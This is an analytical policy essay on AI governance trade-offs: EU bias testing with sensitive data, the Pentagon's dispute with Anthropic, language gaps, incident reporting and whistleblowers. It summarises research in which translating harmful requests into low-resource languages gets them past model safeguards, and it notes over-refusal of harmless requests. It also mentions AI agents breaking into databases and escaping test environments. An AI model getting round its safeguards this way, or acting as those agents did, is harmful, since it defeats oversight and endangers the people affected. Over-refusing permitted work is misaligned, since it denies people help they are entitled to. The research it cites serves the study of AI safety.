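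The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data on health, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects as a special category, which organisations may use only on narrow grounds. The category excludes nationality, sex and age, so Amsterdam could test its welfare model for bias against women and foreigners fairly easily. Testing the same model for bias against disabled or Muslim applicants would have been legally much harder.

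The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to run such tests. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission then proposed letting providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In a joint opinion summarised by Mondaq, the EU's data-protection authorities supported making the Act easier to apply but insisted that this must not lower the protection of personal data.

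The result is Article 4a, part of the Digital Omnibus that came into force in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the article's permission to use sensitive data as exceptional. According to DLA Piper, a provider of a high-risk system may use such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. In the benefits example, the provider would first have to consider whether invented applications from blind people would reveal the fault. They might if the software reacts to the word "blind", but probably wouldn't if it reacts to something nobody thought to include, such as the unusual formatting that a screen reader leaves in a form.

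*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital-rights group EDRi, argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) also calls the change problematic, although disabled people are among those whom bias tests could help most. Their suspicion is reasonable. The Dutch tax authority used nationality data to select parents for investigation, and a list of disabled applicants meant to protect them could just as easily be used to reject them.

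The timing also supports the critics' case. Providers of high-risk systems won't have to check them for bias before December 2027, so the permission to use sensitive data will apply for well over a year before the duty that best justifies it.

A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that this proposal concerns sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, while Article 4a concerns sensitive data used deliberately to look for bias. The fairness argument supports only Article 4a, so a company that wants to keep medical details it happened to collect from the internet needs another justification.

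Part of this conflict is unavoidable, since nobody can compare groups without some information about who belongs to them. How much privacy is lost depends on how the test is designed. An independent body could hold the sensitive data, run the test, give the company only the totals and then delete the records. If a group is very small, even totals can reveal information about individuals, so the body would have to withhold some results. Asking volunteers for their details is less intrusive, but the people most afraid of discrimination are probably the least likely to volunteer.

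### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic let the American military use its model Claude, but its contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

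Hegseth had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief that a federal court in California temporarily blocked one designation in March. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the same court ruled against the government again in August, finding the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal.

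The other designation rested on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that the California ruling had no bearing on it because the two designations were "distinct agency actions". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a risk the law covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the judges accepted the government's concern about Anthropic's ability to influence its models.

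Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues, among other things, that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands until the full court acts.

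The Pentagon's strongest argument is that the government should decide how its AI is used, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not Amodei. A commander also can't plan around a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. On the other side, allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before a model could read millions of messages in an afternoon. A company also knows better than its customers how often its model makes mistakes, which matters a great deal if the model is choosing targets.

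Safety officials see a developer's continued control over its model as a safeguard, and the shutdown promise in the Paris Declaration, which Anthropic signed, depends on that control. But the Pentagon saw Anthropic's influence over Claude as a weakness, much as Mottley worried about depending on a foreign supplier's system that her country couldn't switch off.

The disagreement over terms was probably unavoidable once both sides had stated their positions, but the punishment was avoidable. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon can partly rebut this, because its contractors might build Claude into systems that it depends on. But it could have written a requirement about suppliers'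 control into those contracts and applied it to every AI company. A designation made five days after a failed negotiation looks like a penalty for disagreeing, and other suppliers will notice. Congress could decide which military and surveillance uses of AI are lawful, so that the limits wouldn't depend on a company's contract.

### What gave way

| Conflict | What has given way so far | Who decided |
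|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Safety, since nobody can enforce safeguards on released copies | The developer of each model |
| Redacted evidence | Public accountability | Anthropic |
| Agreements to slow down | Nothing yet, as the lawsuit is undecided | Nobody so far |
| Bias tests | Some privacy, under conditions | EU lawmakers |
| Military contracts | Limits on military use and surveillance | The Pentagon, with one court for it and one against |

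Safety was set back in two of the five cases, if limits on autonomous weapons count as safety, and different parts of responsible AI were set back in three. The public interest in access fared best, since developers remain largely free to release open weights.

An interested party made the decision in each of the disputes over open weights, redactions and military contracts. EU lawmakers settled the bias-test question after hearing objections from the data-protection authorities, and of the five outcomes, only theirs sets detailed public conditions that a regulator can enforce. Those conditions may prove too loose, but a disabled applicant who thinks a company has broken them can complain to a regulator.

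## Where one measure serves several aims

谭 reports that Mia Mottley said at Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI can't protect its people. If she is right, a government can sometimes advance several aims by paying for one measure.

### Does safety depend on inclusion?

Mottley's argument needs four premises:

1. AI can harm people in countries that didn't build it.
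2. Protecting them takes people at home who can test AI systems, regulate them and respond when something goes wrong.
3. Many countries don't have enough such people.
4. Including these countries in AI, through skills, data and computing power, would give them what they lack.

The claim that AI harms cross borders is easy to accept after a year in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. There is also good evidence that many countries lack expertise. In July, the UN's scientific panel warned that poorer nations might be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

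A country doesn't have to provide all of its own protection. Many small countries accept medicines because the World Health Organization or a large foreign regulator has checked them. This could also work for AI dangers that are the same everywhere. A model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent is as dangerous in Bridgetown as in London, so one good test serves both cities if the testers share the result. But a British institute is unlikely to check whether a chatbot responds correctly to Barbadian creole or gives accurate answers about the island's pension rules. Barbados also needs people who can respond the same day if an AI agent attacks a bank in Bridgetown.

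Inclusion is the vaguest part of the argument. Xinhua reports that Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Of these, only testing protects people directly. Rich countries have had the chance to build and use AI, and 83 percent of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, according to Boechat. Yet most don't require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

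The panel's November brief on capacity-building describes three routes for a country: use existing systems, adapt open models, or build its own. Xinhua reports the panel's view that countries can avoid many risks by choosing narrower systems. This applies to risks from a country's own systems, since a tool that recognises crop diseases can't help anyone write a computer virus. Choosing narrower systems doesn't reduce the risk from an agent that somebody else runs abroad.

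So Mottley's argument works for local testers and incident teams, but it doesn't show that cheaper chips make anyone safer.

### Weaker safeguards in other languages

Her best evidence comes from language, where one weakness can make a model less useful, less fair and less safe for the same people. According to UNIN, the panel found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that people can get around safety protections more easily in some of them.

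Developers have much less text to train on in these "low-resource" languages. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85.5 percent of the questions on a standard test in English and 62 percent in Telugu, which has more than 80 million speakers. Models have improved a lot since then, but Boechat reports that the panel still finds them considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French.

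They can also cost more to use. Suppliers usually charge by the token, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* explains that many of these languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing. If a language needs three times as many, a budget that pays for 900,000 answers in English pays for only 300,000 in that language.

In the best-known experiment on safety, also from 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and gave them to GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that the share that got past its safeguards rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent. The 79 percent counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages. In Zulu, the most vulnerable language, the share was about 53 percent, which is still a serious failure. The same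 paper cites a 2024 finding that low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content even when nobody was trying to trick the model, which matters more for ordinary users.

Newer results are less dramatic. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 75 prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 prompts in the other five languages, or 9.3 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference, but the 375 prompts are translations of the same 75, so they are weaker evidence than 375 independent prompts would be. Software did both the translating and the judging, and could have made mistakes in either. Still, a ministry with little money might well adapt a small open model, and would then have to check the safeguards itself.

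*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When a model is about to refuse a harmful request in English, its internal activity contains a characteristic signal. In most of the cases tested, less than a tenth of this signal remained when the harmful requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. The models seemed to represent what the request was about without connecting it to refusal. A weak internal signal doesn't prove that a model will give a harmful answer, so the models' behaviour also needs to be tested.

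There is also evidence that models are not always less safe in languages with fewer speakers online. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports, from 1.9 million responses, that 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. One possible reason is that a model can't give good instructions for a crime in a language it handles poorly, though it can't explain a benefit form in that language either. If a developer improves the model's Hausa without extending the safety training to match, the model may become both more useful and more dangerous. Wider access can therefore create a need for more safety work, which supports Mottley's word "inseparable", though she emphasised this direction less.

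Safeguards can also be too strict. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in twelve South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others let unsafe answers through. Safety verdicts had only 12.8 percent agreement across languages. That figure is less alarming if it requires the verdicts in all twelve languages to match. Even if the verdict in each language were the usual one 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would match it only 14 percent of the time (0.85^12).

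In September 2026, sixty organisations jointly committed to help an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own language within five years (Gibson, 2026, *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language*). The signatories promise better data and benchmarks, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. Whether this improves safety will depend partly on whether the benchmarks test how models respond to dangerous requests, as well as translation and comprehension.

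### One test plan for the benefits office

The ministry with the benefits chatbot could check for all of these problems together. Suppose a tenth of its claimants write in a regional language. The ministry hires native speakers who know the benefit rules, and they write 300 messages in both languages as claimants would, with slang, spelling mistakes and words borrowed from the main language. In 200 messages, someone asks an ordinary question, and in half of these the person qualifies for a benefit. In the remaining 100, which are risky, the writer asks for a neighbour's file, asks for help forging a payslip or mentions suicide.

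All the results below are invented.

| What the testers count | Main language | Regional language | Aim it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 200 ordinary questions | 188 | 158 | Public interest |
| Wrong refusals among 100 people who qualify | 4 | 18 | Responsible AI |
| Harmful answers to 100 risky messages | 1 | 9 | AI safety |

The chatbot is right 94 percent of the time in the main language and 79 percent in the regional one. The average over all users is 92.5 percent, and if the ministry looked only at that figure, it would probably launch the chatbot. But if 5,000 people who qualify ask in the regional language each year, the chatbot will wrongly turn away 900 of them, compared with 200 if it worked as well as it does in the main language.

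A hundred risky messages is a small sample, so the true rate of harmful answers in the regional language could plausibly be between about 5 and 16 percent. Even 5 percent would be bad for a service that people use when they can't pay the rent.

Counting everything in one test also makes it harder for the supplier to fix one problem by creating another. For example, a strict filter might cut harmful answers from nine to two but also make the chatbot refuse many innocent questions, so that correct answers fall from 158 to 130. A test for harmful answers alone would miss that fall.

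The ministry pays once for the native speakers and chatbot access, and other offices can reuse the messages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) presents a similar safety test for a single language, and CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* reports that civil-society groups want shared collections of such tools. The ministry should keep some of its messages secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass the test.

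The ministry could launch the chatbot in the main language and send everyone else to human staff, who would give better answers after a longer wait. Or it could delay the chatbot until it works equally well in both languages, which is fairer in one sense but leaves nine-tenths of claimants without a tool that works for them. Officials could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which option to choose.

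### Incident reports

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, looked for policies that would satisfy both people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe. They proposed more expertise in government, better measurement, outside audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability. Most of these are ways to find out what AI systems do, and people with different fears can agree on the need for that more easily than on what to ban.

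Incident tracking is probably the most useful of these measures. A company or public body that notices harm fills in a standard form and sends it to an office that looks for patterns and warns others. If three ministries use the same chatbot and one reports that it leaks files, the other two can switch it off before it leaks theirs.

Incident reporting works only if everyone uses the same terms. In 2024 the OECD defined an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have caused such harm but didn't is a "hazard". In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting form with 29 items, most of them optional.

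Legal definitions are narrower, as a comparison of three events shows. The first and last are invented.

| Event | OECD | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot unlawfully turns away members of an ethnic minority | Incident | Yes, if it breaches law protecting fundamental rights | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident | Arguable | Arguable |
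| Staff stop an agent just before it deletes claimants' files | Hazard | No | No |

California's form will therefore miss discrimination, by design. A form written only for discrimination would likewise miss safety incidents such as an agent escaping from its test environment before it has hurt anyone. Its questions would be about which group suffered and what decision the system made about them, and neither would have a sensible answer in that case.

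Near misses are valuable because people can learn from them before anyone is harmed. Xinhua reports that António Guterres wants more openness about them so that countries don't have to face the same dangers alone. But a company has little reason to report something nobody else noticed. American aviation has a good solution to this problem. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have sent confidential reports to NASA, which can't punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. An AI version would need limits, since a company shouldn't escape liability for harming someone by reporting it.

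The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. Companies that develop advanced AI answer the same questions about how they assess risks, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and use AI for goals such as health and education, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations submitted the first reports in 2025. The framework covers all three aims in one document, which few other schemes do. However, reporting is voluntary, the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and the reports describe companies' procedures rather than recent failures.

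### Testers with real access

Outside testers with access only to the public version of a chatbot can just ask it questions. If the developer also gives them records of real conversations, they can check whether the chatbot treats some groups worse than others, which no set of invented questions can fully show.

At present, developers mostly decide what testers can examine. According to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*, the UN panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. More expertise in poorer countries won't solve this, because a well-trained tester in Nairobi can't examine records that a company in San Francisco withholds.

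The international network of AI safety institutes has shown that one test can serve several aims. In 2025, its members tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, to see whether they would leak private information or help with crimes. People who knew the languages checked the automated scores. The exercise used open models, though, so no developer had to give permission.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, offers a better model for access. A researcher who wants internal data from a very large platform applies to a national authority, which decides whether the project qualifies. The research must concern systemic risks, which under the law include harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health. The company can object on grounds such as trade secrets, but it doesn't choose which researchers get access. Most AI developers have no comparable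 duty to researchers.

A government without such a law can still set requirements for the AI systems it buys. Arnold and Toner suggest that American agencies should require outside certification for at least some of them. A contract that provided Mottley's emergency switch to Barbados could also guarantee access for testers, though its wording would limit what they could look for. If the contract allows tests "for cybersecurity purposes", a tester who wants to know why the chatbot turns away people with foreign names may have to stop.

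### Employees who speak up

Employees see problems earlier than testers, who usually arrive after a company has decided what to show them. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, told her superiors in a memo that the authority had treated parents in a childcare-benefit case wrongly and should compensate them. They didn't follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only years later. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would handle very capable AI responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

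Palmen was concerned with unfair treatment and Kokotajlo with severe risks, but similar rules would help both kinds of employee. Such rules usually provide a confidential channel to someone outside the organisation, forbid retaliation, and void any contract that bars an employee from reporting. An internal channel alone would have done little for the Dutch parents, since Palmen's superiors already had her memo.

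The EU has the broadest scheme. In November 2025 its AI Office opened an encrypted online channel for reports, which can take a report about biased hiring software as well as one about a dangerous model. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A company that dismisses someone who reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason. However, the whistleblower law mainly protects people who report breaches, and fewer rules apply to hiring software until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

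California's SB 53 is narrower. It gives special protection to employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, and it covers reports of catastrophic danger or violations of the act itself. An engineer who discovers that the company's model marks down Black applicants would have to rely on California's general employment law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. This might be enough, but an engineer who isn't sure whether the bias is illegal may stay quiet.

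### Thresholds, groups and readers

Finlay and her co-author, Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, want the UN to develop a common safety baseline. Finlay would ground it in human-rights law and build it from existing texts, including the OECD's principles and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul. Such a baseline could include all three aims and still serve only one, depending on its details.

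Thresholds are one such detail. Lawmakers set a minimum level of harm so that an office doesn't receive too many trivial reports. If the minimum applies to each event separately, the 900 claimants whom the chatbot wrongly turned away count as 900 small mistakes, none of which has to be reported. If it depends on how many people a fault has affected, an agent that escaped but hurt nobody doesn't have to be reported. A form needs one threshold for the danger of a single event and another for the total effect of a repeated fault.

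Another question is whether anyone has to break the results down by group. Each of the 900 refusals looks like an ordinary decision, so nobody at the benefits office would report them without first comparing the two languages. The claimants wouldn't report them either if they believed what the chatbot told them. Discrimination therefore tends to go unnoticed unless the rules require someone to look for it, and simply inviting people to report incidents won't reveal it.

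Who can file reports and who reads them also matter. If only developers can file them, the office will hear only about the failures that developers notice and worry about. Claimants, caseworkers and charities should also be able to file reports, in the language they speak. An office staffed entirely with cybersecurity experts may give low priority to a complaint about pensions, however good the form is. The office doesn't need a specialist in everything, because it could pass that complaint to the equality regulator, send a report about an escaped agent to the safety institute, and ask both a month later what they had done.
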